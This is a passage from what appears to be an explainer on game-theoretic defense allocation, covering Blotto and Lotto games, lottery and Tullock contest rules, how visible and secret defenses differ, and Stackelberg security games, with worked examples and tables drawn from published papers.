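|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.83 | 3.53 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.83 | 1.76 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.83 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 |

If the defender splits resources evenly, the attacker chooses the most valuable target and the defender expects to lose about 3.5. The best defense reduces the expected loss to 2.

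The defender can find the best defense by adding guards a little at a time, always where the expected loss is highest. The first unit goes to the most valuable target and cuts its expected loss from 10 to 5, the same as the second target's. The defender then adds guards to both targets, keeping their expected losses equal, until the 5.5 units run out and both losses are 2. Moving guards from one target to the other would raise one of the losses above 2, and the attacker would strike that target.

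The third target gets its first guard only when the expected loss at the other two has fallen to 1, which takes 13 units. In general, if the defender protects k targets with a total value of V, the worst expected loss is

AV/(D + kA).

Here that is 15/7.5, or 2.

### Why some targets get nothing

The defender does best to leave the third target undefended, even though an attack there would be certain to succeed, because the attacker would gain only 1 from it and can expect to gain 2 elsewhere. Moving half a unit there from the most valuable target would reduce the expected loss from an attack on the third target from 1 to 0.67, but the attacker would not have attacked it anyway. The expected loss from an attack on the most valuable target would rise from 2 to 2.22.

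Bier applies this reasoning to the grants that the US government gave states to prepare for terrorism. At the time, a formula guaranteed every state 0.75 percent of the money, so about 40 percent of the total went out in equal shares regardless of risk. An official in a rural county of Washington state complained that the county was receiving equipment it wouldn't use, which could have gone to Seattle. Officials from small states replied that their citizens had a right to the same protection as anyone else, an argument about fairness that can't be settled with a model based only on expected losses.

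A defender who can spend money on other things has more reason to leave targets undefended as their number grows. Suppose the defender expects one attack, each target is worth 100, and spending 1 on a target cuts the chance that an attack there succeeds from 100% to 50%. Protecting every target then saves 50 on average. This is worthwhile with 20 targets, when it costs 20, but with 200 targets it costs 200, four times what it saves. Protecting only some targets mostly diverts the attack to the others.

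Bier and her coauthors find that, with enough identical targets, the best policy is to defend none of them. Bier calls defending large numbers of individual assets "a hopeless task." If one target is more likely to be attacked than any of the others, the defender should spend as if it were the only target. But with enough other targets, even a very valuable target may not be worth guarding if the attacker is no more likely to choose it than the others.

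### How protection moves the attack

Guarding one target makes the others more attractive to attackers. Bier imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but costs so much that only owners of buildings over 100 stories install it. If terrorists then attack 99-story buildings, the technology benefits those owners greatly but the public very little. Similarly, in practice, as governments improved the defenses of official and military targets, terrorists turned more to businesses and private citizens.

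A defense can also be meant to redirect attacks. *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, which applies the model of Bier and her coauthors, lists deterring attacks and deflecting them to less important targets among the defender's aims. Bier suggests that occasional small attacks could be a sign that a defense is working.

Now suppose the defender still values the three targets at 10, 5 and 1, but knows that the attacker values them at 5, 10 and 1. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, proves that the defender should minimize the attacker's best expected gain, even though that gain no longer equals the defender's loss. The defender therefore puts 1.5 units on the first target and 4 on the second, which leaves the attacker with an expected gain of 2 from attacking either.

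In equilibrium the attacker strikes whichever of the two targets gives the defender the smaller expected loss, because the defender could always change the attacker's choice by moving a small amount of force. The attacker therefore strikes the second target, where the defender's expected loss is only 1.

If the defender receives one more unit and puts it on the second target, the attacker's expected gain there drops to 1.67. The attacker then strikes the first target instead, and the defender's expected loss rises from 1 to 4. Bier calls a target like the second "too secure." If the defender can't improve the weaker target, it would do better to leave the extra unit unused.

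Separate owners have little reason to avoid diverting attacks to each other's targets. Bier suggests that when the US Postal Service made its mail more secure, it may have shifted some of the risk to private carriers such as Federal Express. Each owner counts an attack that moves to someone else's target as a benefit, so together they spend more than a single defender responsible for all the targets would.

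An attacker may also decide that no target is worth attacking. In the first example, where both sides agree on values, a defense of more than 5.5 units deters the attacker completely if an attack costs it 2. If an attack costs only 1, complete deterrence takes more than 13 units. Bier notes that when there are many targets, raising the attacker's costs, for instance by threatening retaliation, may therefore work better than guarding targets individually.

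### Unequal values in the Blotto game

In the Blotto game the attacker can strike several targets at once and can't see how the defender has divided its forces. Gross solved the version with unequal values and equal budgets in 1950. His method, which Kovenock and Roberson describe, extends the triangle method that he and Wagner used for three hills. The player sorts the targets into three groups, treats each group as a single hill, and divides each group's force among its targets in proportion to value.

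A target with 30 percent of the total value receives between zero and 60 percent of the budget, and 30 percent on average. This method works only if no target is worth more than half the total value.

Kovenock and Roberson's results cover unequal resources under average budgets. If both sides agree on the values, each side's average force at a target is again proportional to the target's value. Suppose the defender has 20 units and the attacker has 10. At a target with 30 percent of the value, the defender places a random amount between 0 and 12, averaging 6. The attacker again stays away half the time and sends an average of 3 units overall.

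As with equally valuable targets, the attacker gains nothing by shifting force between targets within these ranges. If all the targets together are worth 100, an extra unit of force at the target worth 30 adds one-twelfth to the chance of taking it, a gain of 2.5. At a target worth 3, the defender never places more than 1.2 units, so an extra unit adds five-sixths to the chance of taking it, which is also a gain of 2.5.

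Every target therefore falls with the same probability, A/(2D), or 25 percent here. In the three-target example, the chances of a successful attack were 20, 40 and 100 percent, and the most valuable target was the safest. The Blotto defender also gives its most valuable targets the most protection, but the attacker sends more force there too. The defender can't leave any target undefended, because an attacker who can strike everywhere would take the undefended ones with very little force.

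#### When the two sides disagree

Disagreement about values can help both sides. Kovenock and Roberson work through a case in which the two sides have equal resources and agree about targets making up 10 percent of the total value. Each side values half of the remaining targets nine times as highly as its opponent does. If they agreed about every target, each would win half of the total value on average. With this disagreement, there is an equilibrium in which each wins an average of 82 percent of the total value by its own valuation, because, eight times out of nine, each side leaves alone the targets that its opponent values more.

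But the same game has four other equilibria. In the two most lopsided, one side wins 93 percent of what it values and the other 54 percent. The theory doesn't determine which of the five will occur. Nor can a side guarantee itself its equilibrium result whatever its opponent does, as it could if both sides agreed on the targets' values.

#### What hard budgets leave unsolved

In the 20-against-10 example, the attacker sometimes sends as many as 12 units to the target with 30 percent of the value, which is impossible under a hard budget of 10. The proportional strategies fail whenever one target holds more than A/(2D) of the total value. That threshold is 25 percent for a defender with twice the attacker's resources and 5 percent for one with ten times as much. The solved cases are therefore unlikely to cover a strong defender with one target worth much more than the rest.

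Kovenock and Roberson show that the proportional strategies work under hard budgets if there are at least 2D/A targets at each level of value. When the defender has twice the attacker's resources, that means at least four targets of each value. Ten targets that all differ in value, none of them above 25 percent, meet neither condition. As of 2026, Paarporn and Marden still describe exact formulas for the hard-budget game as hard to find except in special cases, though algorithms can compute strategies for many of the others.

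### Which new targets raise the cost

For two cases, the table gives the resource ratio D/A that the defender needs to keep its expected loss at 2 as it defends more targets. In the first, the attacker sees the defenses and strikes one target under the lottery rule. In the second, the attacker can strike many targets under average budgets and the winner-take-all rule, and the loss is the total over all targets.

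| Targets | Ratio needed, one strike | Ratio needed, many strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Values 10, 5 and 1 | 5.5 | 4 |
| The same, plus one worth 1 | 5.5 | 4.25 |
| The same, plus one worth 10 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| The same, plus 1,000 worth 1 | 5.5 | 254 |
| The same, plus 100 worth 10 | 405.5 | 254 |

Against a single strike, a thousand minor targets add nothing to the resources the defender needs. Each new target worth 10 adds four times the attacker's resources, so the requirement grows in proportion to the number of critical targets, meaning those worth more than the loss the defender is willing to accept. If the defender wanted to reduce its expected loss to 0.5, it would also have to guard the thousand minor targets, each worth 1, which would take 1,000 units.

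When the attacker can strike many targets, only their total value matters. Adding one minor target barely changes the ratio, but a thousand of them take as many resources to defend as a hundred targets each worth ten times as much. A defender who only wanted to keep the same share of the total value would need no increase in any row.

A defender should therefore have a good reason before assuming there will be only one strike. That assumption may be reasonable for a terrorist cell that is unlikely to survive its first attack, but it would be a poor one for thieves who can come back every week.

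### When the values are uncertain

All of this assumes that someone can assign a numerical value to each target. Attackers may also care about things the defender would not think to count. Bier gives the example of the Statue of Liberty, which may attract terrorists out of proportion to the deaths or economic damage an attack would cause.

Leveling its own expected losses gives the defender some protection against this. With 4, 1.5 and 0 units on the three targets, a strike by a one-unit attacker causes an expected loss of at most 2, whatever the attacker wants. A defender who instead acts on a belief that the attacker values the first two targets at 5 and 10 would place 1.5 units on the first and 4 on the second. If the belief is right, the defender's expected loss falls to 1. If the attacker shares the defender's values, the loss is 4, which is worse than with an even split. Good intelligence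 about an attacker's aims can be very valuable, but acting on a wrong guess can be worse than making no guess.

The guarantee still depends on the defender knowing what its own targets are worth. If the target valued at 1 turns out to be worth 6, perhaps because other systems rely on it, the defender has left a value of 6 unguarded.

Whether the defender should leave any target undefended also depends on how the uncertainty is modeled. Hausken (2014), in *Choosing what to protect when attacker resources and asset valuations are uncertain*, contrasts the result of Bier and her coauthors with a model by Nikoofal and Zhuang, in which the defender knows only bounds on the attacker's valuations and leaves no target undefended.

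Some attackers don't maximize their expected gain. Qian, Haskell and Tambe, in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, point to evidence that terrorist groups often avoid risk. A cautious enough attacker would choose the undefended target, for a certain gain of 1, over a 20 percent chance of gaining 10. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, consider attackers who respond only partly to the defenses they face. If an attacker picks among the three targets at random, the defender loses about 1.7 on average with the leveled defense, compared with 1.9 with an even split. In both cases the defender loses less than 2.

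A change in the size of the attack is more serious. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* finds that a stronger defense can lead an attacker to reduce its effort, or to increase it to offset the lower chance of success. If the attacker in the three-target example responded by sending two units instead of one, the worst expected loss under the same defense would rise from 2 to 3.3.

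## Theory: when chance decides each contest

One attacker facing four guards wins a fifth of the time under the lottery rule but never under the winner-take-all rule. The choice of rule changes how much force a defender needs, and it can change whether an attacker should concentrate its force or spread it out.

Kovenock and Roberson describe the winner-take-all rule as representing contests where luck plays little part, or where the model already includes everything that affects the outcome. Under the lottery rule, each unit of force works like a ticket in a draw. The draw stands for luck and whatever the model leaves out, such as a tired guard or a faulty alarm.

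### Dividing force in proportion to value

An early solution under the lottery rule came from advertising. Friedman (1958), in *Game-Theory Models in the Allocation of Advertising Expenditures*, studied how competing firms should divide fixed budgets among different markets. He worked at M&M's Candies. In the equilibrium he found, both sides divide their resources in proportion to the value of each target, and the defender holds an average share of the total value equal to

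D/(D + A).

This share doesn't depend on the number of targets, just as under the winner-take-all rule. But the weaker side does better under the lottery rule. A defender with 20 units against an attacker's 10 loses a third of the total value, compared with a quarter under the winner-take-all rule. For a much stronger defender, the lottery rule nearly doubles the loss.

Suppose the targets are worth 100 in total. The defender puts 6 of its 20 units on a target worth 30, and the attacker sends 3 of its 10. At a target worth 3, the defender places 0.6 units and the attacker 0.3. At either target, a small increase in the attacker's force gains it value at a rate of about 2.2 per unit, so it gains nothing by moving a small amount between them. Moving a larger amount makes the attacker worse off, because each further unit at a target adds less than the one before.

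Neither side needs to randomize or keep its plan secret. If the defender announced its allocation, the attacker would still do best to divide its force in proportion to the targets' values.

In the earlier example with targets worth 10, 5 and 1, the defender left the least valuable target empty because the attacker could strike only once. If the attacker can split its force, the defender should put a sixteenth of its resources on that target, matching the target's share of the total value.

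### When every target must hold

Now suppose the defender must hold all n targets, both budgets are fixed, and luck at one target is independent of luck at the others. If the defender puts d units on every target and the attacker sends a₁, a₂ and so on, the chance that everything holds is

1/[(1 + a₁/d) × (1 + a₂/d) × … × (1 + aₙ/d)].

The attacker wants to make the product in the brackets as large as possible. The logarithm of this product is a sum of terms log(1 + a/d), one for each target. Each term is concave, meaning it rises more and more slowly as a grows. An extra bit of force therefore adds most where the attacker has sent least, so the attacker does best by spreading its force evenly.

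The defender's problem has the same shape. Against an even attack of a units per target, the logarithm of its chance is a sum of terms log(d/(d + a)), which are concave in d. It should spread evenly too, and everything holds with probability

(D/(D + A))^n.

For example, suppose a defender has 90 units on ten targets, nine on each, and the attacker has 10 units. If the attacker sends one unit to each target, each unit has a 10 percent chance of winning, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. Sending all ten to one target succeeds only 53 percent of the time, because the first unit adds 10 percentage points to the chance of winning there but the tenth adds less than 3.

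Under the winner-take-all rule, the same ten units would be certain to win if the attacker sent them all to one target and certain to fail if the attacker spread them. An attacker who knows that the defense is even should therefore concentrate its units under that rule and spread them when chance decides each contest.

The next table gives the resource ratio D/A that the defender needs to hold 90 percent of targets on average (the count objective) or to have a 90 percent chance of holding all of them (the weakest-link objective). The winner-take-all rows assume average budgets. The lottery rows apply to both hard and average budgets, because at these ratios neither side gains by varying its total from round to round. All the ratios are calculated from formulas whose sources are listed in the last column.

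| Objective and rule | Ratio for n targets | 10 targets | 100 targets | 1,000 targets | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count, winner-take-all | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Paarporn and Marden |
| Count, lottery | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | Friedman |
| Weakest link, winner-take-all | 5n | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | Paarporn and Marden |
| Weakest link, lottery | about 9.5n | 94 | 949 | 9,491 | Derived above |

For a well-funded defender, the choice of rule changes the required budget by a factor of about two, while the choice of objective can change it by a factor of a thousand. The rule matters much more when the defender's budget is far below what is required. With 100 targets and 10 times the attacker's budget, the defender holds every target 5 percent of the time under the winner-take-all rule with average budgets, but only 0.007 percent of the time under the lottery rule with fixed budgets.

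Most of that difference comes from the freedom to gamble. If the lottery defender also had to meet its budget only on average, it could leave every target unguarded about 90 percent of the time and defend with 99 times the attacker's resources in the remaining rounds. It would then hold every target almost 4 percent of the time. Gambling this way helps whenever the defender has less than n − 1 times the attacker's resources.

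### When each side chooses how much to spend

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analyze the weakest-link objective under the lottery rule when both sides pay for the force they use. The defender values keeping the whole system at v_D, and the attacker values breaking it at v_A. If v_D is at least n − 1 times v_A, the two sides spend in proportion to their valuations and spread their force evenly. Everything holds with probability

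(v_D/(v_D + v_A))^n.

This is the fixed-budget formula with valuations in place of budgets. The two rules lead to quite different behavior in the earlier example of chosen spending, which had ten targets, a defender who valued the system at $50 million and an attacker who valued breaking it at $1 million.

| | Winner-take-all | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| How often the attacker strikes | 20% of the time | Always |
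| Targets attacked in each strike | One | All ten |
| Attacker's average spending | $100,000 | About $161,000 |
| Defender's average spending | $5 million | About $8 million |
| Chance that everything holds | 90% | 82% |

Under the lottery rule, the attacker spends about $16,000 on every target and earns an average profit of roughly $19,000, so it has no reason to stay away. The defender could make every attack unprofitable by spending $1 million on each target. But as in the earlier game where unspent resources keep their value, it wouldn't keep paying for guards once the attacks stopped.

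The defender can hope to keep less as the number of targets grows. With 51 targets, it spends as much as it expects to gain. With more than 51, it sometimes gives up without spending anything. Clark and Konrad find that the defender's net gain is zero when there are many targets, even if it has an advantage at each one.

The same is true of the required ratio under fixed budgets. If every guard were worth ten attackers, the defender would need about 0.95n times the attacker's resources, instead of 9.5n, for a 90 percent chance of holding every target. The requirement would still grow in proportion to the number of targets.

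### How decisive a larger force is

The Tullock rule, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, covers the range between pure chance and winner-take-all. A side with x units against y wins with probability

x^r/(x^r + y^r).

The exponent r sets how much superior force matters. When r is 1, this is the lottery rule, and three units beat two 60 percent of the time. They win 69 percent of the time when r is 2 and 88 percent when it is 5. As r grows without limit, the rule approaches winner-take-all. When r is near zero, each side has about an even chance of winning any contest, however many units the two sides commit.

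*Multi-Item Contests* (Robson, 2005) extends Friedman's result to exponents of 1 or less. If the exponent is the same everywhere and neither side has a built-in advantage, both sides still divide their resources in proportion to value, and the defender holds a share D^r/(D^r + A^r) of the total value. To keep 90 percent, the defender needs 9 times the attacker's resources when r is 1 but 81 times when r is one-half, because a lower exponent gives chance a larger role and makes extra force less useful.

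Above 1, a small force becomes less effective for its size, and the attacker has more reason to concentrate. The table gives the chance of success, again calculated by arithmetic, for an attacker with 10 units who needs to win only one of the same ten targets, each with nine guards.

| Exponent r | Spread over all ten | Split between two | All on one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 67% | 51% |
| 1 (lottery) | 65% | 59% | 53% |
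| 1.2 | 50% | 55% | 53% |
| 2 | 12% | 42% | 55% |
| No limit (winner-take-all) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The best attack changes quickly as the exponent rises. Even at an exponent of 2, where luck still matters a lot, a defender could be wrong to expect an attack spread thinly across all targets.

A high exponent can also rule out an equilibrium in which neither side randomizes. *Interconnected Contests* (2025) proves that such an equilibrium exists for exponents up to 1 in a model where two sides choose their effort on several battlefields. Kovenock and Roberson note that in a single contest between equal sides, where effort reduces a side's payoff, no such equilibrium exists once the exponent is above 2.

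### When both sides abandon a target

Either side may have an advantage that doesn't come from the resources it commits. Robson gives the example of political parties with loyal voters in certain districts. When such advantages multiply the force a side sends, both sides put more into the closer contests. Suppose the lottery rule applies, the sides have equal resources, and two targets are equally valuable, but the contest is even at one and the defender has a nine-to-one advantage at the other. Both sides then put about 74 percent of their resources into the even contest.

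Under these rules neither side leaves a target empty, because even a tiny force would take it. Robson therefore also considers advantages that count as force already in place. Suppose each side has 10 units to allocate, in addition to 5 units already at a main target worth 100 and 3 already at a minor target. As long as the minor target is worth no more than 20, both sides send all their new resources to the main one, and each wins the minor target half the time. Raising the minor target's value from 10 to 15 therefore changes neither side's allocation, but if the value rises to 30, both send some resources there.

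Here both sides may abandon the same target every time, whereas in the winner-take-all game with fixed budgets the weaker side chooses at random which targets to leave empty. A quiet target may therefore be one that neither side has secured, but where existing strength makes further spending not worthwhile.

### When luck cancels out

Independent luck at each target hurts a defender who must hold all of them, but it can help a stronger side that needs only a majority. If the defender has 1.5 times the attacker's resources and both sides spread them evenly, the lottery rule gives the defender a 60 percent chance of holding each target. Its chance of holding a majority is 75 percent with 11 targets and about 98 percent with 101. Good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many targets, so the side with more resources nearly always wins the majority.

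This can also rule out an equilibrium in fixed plans. Kovenock and Roberson report results for two equal sides that pay for their force and compete for a single prize, which goes to the side that takes a majority of an odd number of targets. An equilibrium without randomizing exists with five targets or fewer, but not with seven or more, because so many independent draws make the overall result too sensitive to small differences in force. With seven or more, each side randomizes its total spending but still spreads it evenly across the targets.

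### Repeated attempts

An attack that has a 1 percent chance of success is likely to succeed eventually if the attacker can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. To keep the total risk at 10 percent, the defender would have to reduce the chance per attempt to about 0.1 percent. The arithmetic is the same for 100 targets that must all hold.

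The number of attempts matters less when the attacker must split one budget among them. Suppose 90 units guard a single target and the attacker has 10. Under the lottery rule, one attack with all ten units succeeds 10 percent of the time. With ten attacks of one unit each, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 10.5 percent, because the attacker uses up its force while the same guards face every attempt. If the attacker instead gets a fresh 10 units each time, that chance rises to 65 percent. Repeated attacks are therefore most dangerous when each one takes few resources or when the attacker's resources renew.

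The 63 percent figure also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a building has an unlocked door, and the attacker checks every door on the first visit. If they are all locked and nothing changes, another 99 visits won't help, so the total risk stays at 1 percent. But an attacker who learns from each failure could have a better than 63 percent chance of success.

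Catching attackers can limit the risk even when attempts are independent. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, each failure carries a 10 percent chance of capture, and capture ends the campaign, then even an attacker willing to continue indefinitely has only about a 9 percent chance of ever succeeding. This protection works poorly against attackers whom the defender can't identify or reach.

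### Which rule fits which attack

Paarporn and Marden suggest the lottery rule for radio jamming, where more resources improve a countermeasure's chances but do not guarantee success in a particular engagement. For cybersecurity investment, they suggest a rule that divides each target's value in proportion to the resources each side spends there. Under the count objective, this rule gives the same average result as the lottery rule.

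Software intrusion probably involves both kinds of contest. Suppose an attacker and a defender search for the same flaw, and each side's chance of finding it in the next hour is constant and proportional to the number of people searching. The attacker's chance of finding it first is then exactly its share of the searchers, as under the lottery rule. But once the flaw is found, a reliable exploit may work every time on an unpatched machine and never on a patched one, so repeating the attack on the same machine gives the same result unless the machine is patched in between.

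For physical sabotage, the exponent probably depends on the method. An armed raid on a guarded depot may be close to winner-take-all if the larger force usually prevails. Smuggling a bomb past a checkpoint depends more on chance, since a small package can get through a strong defense.

Persuasion seems closer to the lottery rule, or to an exponent below 1, because people's existing beliefs and personal contacts also affect what they decide. A campaign that outspends its rival two to one would not normally expect to win every voter. The objective depends on the persuader's goal. Changing some people's minds fits the count objective, winning a vote takes a majority, and an attacker who needs one employee to reveal a password faces a weakest-link defense.

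Data could help settle the exponent r. Under the Tullock rule, doubling the attacker's resources multiplies its odds of success by 2^r. If doubling the hours available to an attacking team raises its success rate from 20 to 33 percent, the odds double and r is 1. If the rate rises to 50 percent, the odds quadruple and r is 2.

Ordinary attack records are weak evidence for this estimate, because attackers choose targets they expect to beat and defenders put more guards where they expect trouble. A better test would randomly assign attacking teams different amounts of time against similar defenses. Repeating the same attack on an unchanged defense would also show whether attempts are independent or the first result determines the rest.

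Even a careful test would probably cover only a narrow range of ratios. An exponent that fits contests at two to one or five to one may not fit those at 949 to one, the ratio in the table for a defender who must hold all 100 targets. At that ratio, the defender's risk may depend mostly on rare failures that extra resources do little to prevent, such as a mistake by a trusted employee.

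## Theory: what each side can see before it commits

In the earlier winner-take-all example, a defender with 20 units who randomizes in secret over ten equally valuable targets loses 2.5 of them on average to an attacker with 10 units. If the defender instead posts two units on each target where the attacker can see them, the attacker takes five, assuming it wins ties.

A defender who spreads D units evenly and visibly over n targets puts D/n units on each, so an attacker with A units can capture a share A/D of the targets, to within one target. Against the secret defense, the attacker's share is A/(2D). Seeing the defense therefore doubles the defender's loss, whatever the number of targets. A defender who can't hide its allocation needs ten times the attacker's resources to keep 90 percent of its targets, instead of five times.

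The attacker gains from seeing the guards because it can send just enough force to win. Against a secret defense, it loses half the contests it enters and usually sends more force than necessary to those it wins.

The defender does worst if it randomizes and the attacker sees the result before attacking. The defender's allocations are spread evenly between 0 and 2D/n, where D is its budget and n is the number of targets, and the attacker takes the least defended targets first. When there are many targets, taking the least defended share q requires q²D, so an attacker with budget A can take a share √(A/D).

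| Resource ratio D/A | Loss, secret random defense | Loss, visible even defense | Loss, random defense the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 5% | 10% | 32% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1% | 10% |

A leak hurts a strong defender most. If a defender with 100 times the attacker's resources has its random plan leaked, it loses 20 times as many targets as it would if the plan stayed secret. If it instead gives up on secrecy and spreads its guards evenly, it loses only twice as many.

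### When every target must hold

Under the weakest-link objective, a visible fixed defense with fewer than nA units always fails against an attacker who can send all A units to one place, because at least one of the n targets has fewer than A guards. In the earlier example with ten targets and a ratio of 9.5, the defender's 90 percent chance of holding everything falls to zero if the attacker can see which target is short of guards.

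When budgets are limits on average spending per round, a defender with more than n times the attacker's resources is twice as likely to lose a target if its defense is visible. If the defender spreads its D units evenly, the attacker needs D/n units to take one target, and with an average budget of A it has enough to do this in a share nA/D of rounds. Against a secret defense, it succeeds half as often. To have a 90 percent chance of holding all n targets, the defender therefore needs 10n times the attacker's resources if its defense is visible and 5n times if it is secret.

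### Seeing part of the defense

Few attackers see everything. Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf (2024), in *General Lotto Games with Scouts*, studied a problem from the Dutch Ministry of Defence about drones that spot enemy troops on their way to a battle. One side sees the other's force at a target with probability u before it commits its own. If the scout is an attacker weaker than the defender, the defender's loss is

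- (u + A/D)/2 if u is less than A/D
- A/D if u is at least A/D.

At a target it can see, the attacker needs D/n units on average for a certain win, which gives it twice as many wins per unit as it gets at targets it can't see. It therefore matches the guards at every target it sees and uses the rest of its budget on the others, where a win is uncertain. Once matching the visible guards takes its whole budget, seeing more targets doesn't help.

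A defender with ten times the attacker's resources loses 5 percent if the attacker sees nothing and 10 percent if it sees a tenth of the targets. Seeing more than a tenth doesn't help the attacker if the defender responds well. Brethouwer and colleagues find that the defender should keep randomizing while u is below A/D and send the same force every time when u is above it, so that scouting reveals nothing new. The formulas are exact for a single target, and for several targets they give the most that the scouting side can gain.

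The attacker may also see only some of the defender's units at each target. Paarporn and Marden give a formula for a defender who places some units publicly and the rest in secret. A defender with 20 units against an attacker's 10 loses 25 percent of its targets if all its units are secret, 27 percent if half are public, 35 percent if nine-tenths are public, and 50 percent if all are public.

By contrast, an attacker who sees every guard at half the targets takes 50 percent. A defender who has to show some of its force should therefore show part of it at every target and keep the rest hidden, even if the hidden part is small. Hiding two units out of 20 prevents more than half of the extra loss from visibility.

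### Publishing the odds

As in the earlier coin-toss example, when one side's gain is the other's loss, a defender who randomizes with the equilibrium odds loses nothing by publishing them, as long as the outcome stays secret. Those odds already limit the defender's expected loss from every possible attack, including the best attack by someone who knows them. A defender who uses other odds doesn't have this protection. For example, if guards tend to avoid the far gate on cold nights, an attacker who learns this can exploit it.

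When the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, announcing the odds can help the defender. Leader-follower games, also called Stackelberg games, describe this situation. The defender commits to a random plan, and the attacker observes the probabilities and picks its best response. The defender can always commit to the odds it would have used anyway, so it does at least as well as in a game where both sides move at once, as long as the attacker breaks ties in its favor. (It can usually ensure this by adjusting the odds slightly.)

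*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with one guard, three targets and an attacker who hits two of them.

| | Defender's loss if guarded | Defender's loss if unguarded | Attacker's gain if guarded | Attacker's gain if unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Targets 2 and 3 (each) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

An attack on target 1 is a disaster even with the guard there, because the guard reduces the loss by only 1. The defender therefore has little reason to post the guard there if the attacker can't observe the odds. In equilibrium the guard covers target 2 or 3 with equal probability, the attacker hits target 1 and one of the others, and the defender loses 12.5 on average.

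If the defender can announce its odds, it guards target 1 two-thirds of the time and each of the others one-sixth of the time. The attacker then expects to gain 5/3 from attacking any target. If the defender guards target 1 slightly more often, the attacker directs both attacks at the other two targets, and the defender's loss falls to 5. Guarding target 1 helps almost entirely because the attacker knows about it.

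#### When the defender needn't know who is watching

A defender often can't tell whether attackers have studied its patrols. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that this doesn't matter if the attacker hits only one target and any guard assigned to a group of targets could instead cover just part of it. The defender's best plan to announce is then also an equilibrium plan against an attacker who sees nothing. Their model fits airport checkpoints, where each team covers one place, better than air marshals, who must fly complete round trips.

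In their simulations, the two solutions almost always agreed for a single attack, even when the condition on guards failed. The solutions disagreed fairly often when the attacker could hit several targets, which is also when adding targets causes the defender the most trouble.

Leader-follower solutions require the defender to know what the attacker wants, because the defender has to predict how the attacker will respond to the odds. The attacker only needs to observe those odds.

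### Whether to reveal the total

So far the attacker has known how many units the defender has. *A General Lotto game with asymmetric budget uncertainty* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2021) solves the average-budget game when one side's total is private and can take two values. Suppose the defender has either 60 or 20 units, with equal probability. The table uses the paper's formulas to compare secrecy and disclosure against two kinds of attacker. One has a fixed 10 units, and the other buys as many as it likes at a cost of 1 each and values the targets at 100 in total.

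| What the attacker knows | Average loss, attacker has 10 units | Average loss, attacker buys its units |
|---|---|---|
| The defender's exact total | 16.7% | 34% |
| Only that 60 and 20 are equally likely | 12.5% | 55% |

Secrecy helps against the fixed attacker, which has to choose one strategy for both cases and so fits neither of them well.

Disclosure works better against the attacker who buys its units. If the attacker knows the defender has 60 units, it doesn't attack, because each unit it buys wins at most 0.83, less than the unit costs. If it knows the defender has 20, it buys about 32 and takes 68 percent of the targets. If it doesn't know which number the defender has, it expects to profit and buys about 45, even though the defender may have 60.

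The defender can do better still by bluffing occasionally. Suppose it always displays its strength when it has 60 units, and convincingly fakes that display slightly less than a third of the time when it has 20. An attacker who sees the display then expects to face a little over 50 units on average, just enough to make attacking unprofitable. The average loss falls to about 23 percent.

But the attacker has to believe that imitations are rare. If a weak defender could always stage one, the attacker would learn nothing from the display and the loss would return to 55 percent. A parade of real equipment may therefore be a more useful signal than a press release.

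*Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games* (2022) studies a player who can send signals about its private budget to an opponent, who then decides how much to invest. It finds cases in which signaling doubles the sender's payoff. Hiding a budget can also help against opponents who choose their spending. Paarporn and colleagues consider a commander who fights separate opponents on two fronts, where using resources is costly for everyone. The commander can earn up to four times as much by randomizing each front's budget as by using the best fixed division.

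Whether a defender should disclose its total resources therefore depends on how the attacker would respond. A defender strong enough to make an attack unprofitable should reveal its strength. If the attacker will use everything it has regardless, the defender should keep its total secret.

### Deterring attacks without showing where the guards are

A defender can also announce how many guards it has while hiding where they are. Suppose each of ten targets is worth 10 to the attacker, each attack uses resources worth 6, and a guard always stops an attack. If the attacker can see the guards, the defender needs ten of them to deter every attack, because the attacker would gain a net 4 from any unguarded target. If the defender announces that five guards are at random targets, the attacker would gain 5 on average from an attack that uses 6, so five guards are enough. If the defender also hid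 the guards' existence, they would not deter the attacker.

This saving depends on guards coming in whole units and on the attacker striking only once. If the attacker could probe targets with little loss, it could keep trying until it found an unguarded one.

Visible guards can also reveal a weakness. Suppose ten sites are each worth 10 to both sides, and an attack succeeds half the time at nine of them but always at the tenth, which has a broken alarm. An attacker who doesn't know about the alarm picks a site at random, and the defender expects to lose 5.5. If the defender visibly sends guards who reduce the chance of success at the tenth site to 80 percent, the attacker can work out why they are there and attack that site, which raises the expected loss to 8. Visible guards are worth sending only if they bring the chance of success below 55 percent, while hidden guards would help at any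 strength because the attacker would still pick at random.

#### Moving the attack elsewhere

Visible guards can send the attacker to a different target, but this does little for a defender who owns all the targets and values them as the attacker does, because the attack still lands on something the defender owns. *When showing your hand pays off* (2020) finds that a contest between only two players is too simple for public commitments to usefully draw the adversary away from valuable targets. *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (2021) identifies cases where such commitments do help, including in a version of the game where the two sides value targets differently.

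#### Attackers who can refuse

*Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence* (Mott, Grimsman and Paarporn, 2026) models an attack on two targets by people who refuse to take part if their chance of capture is too high. Each guard can catch one attacker, and a target falls if any attacker gets through.

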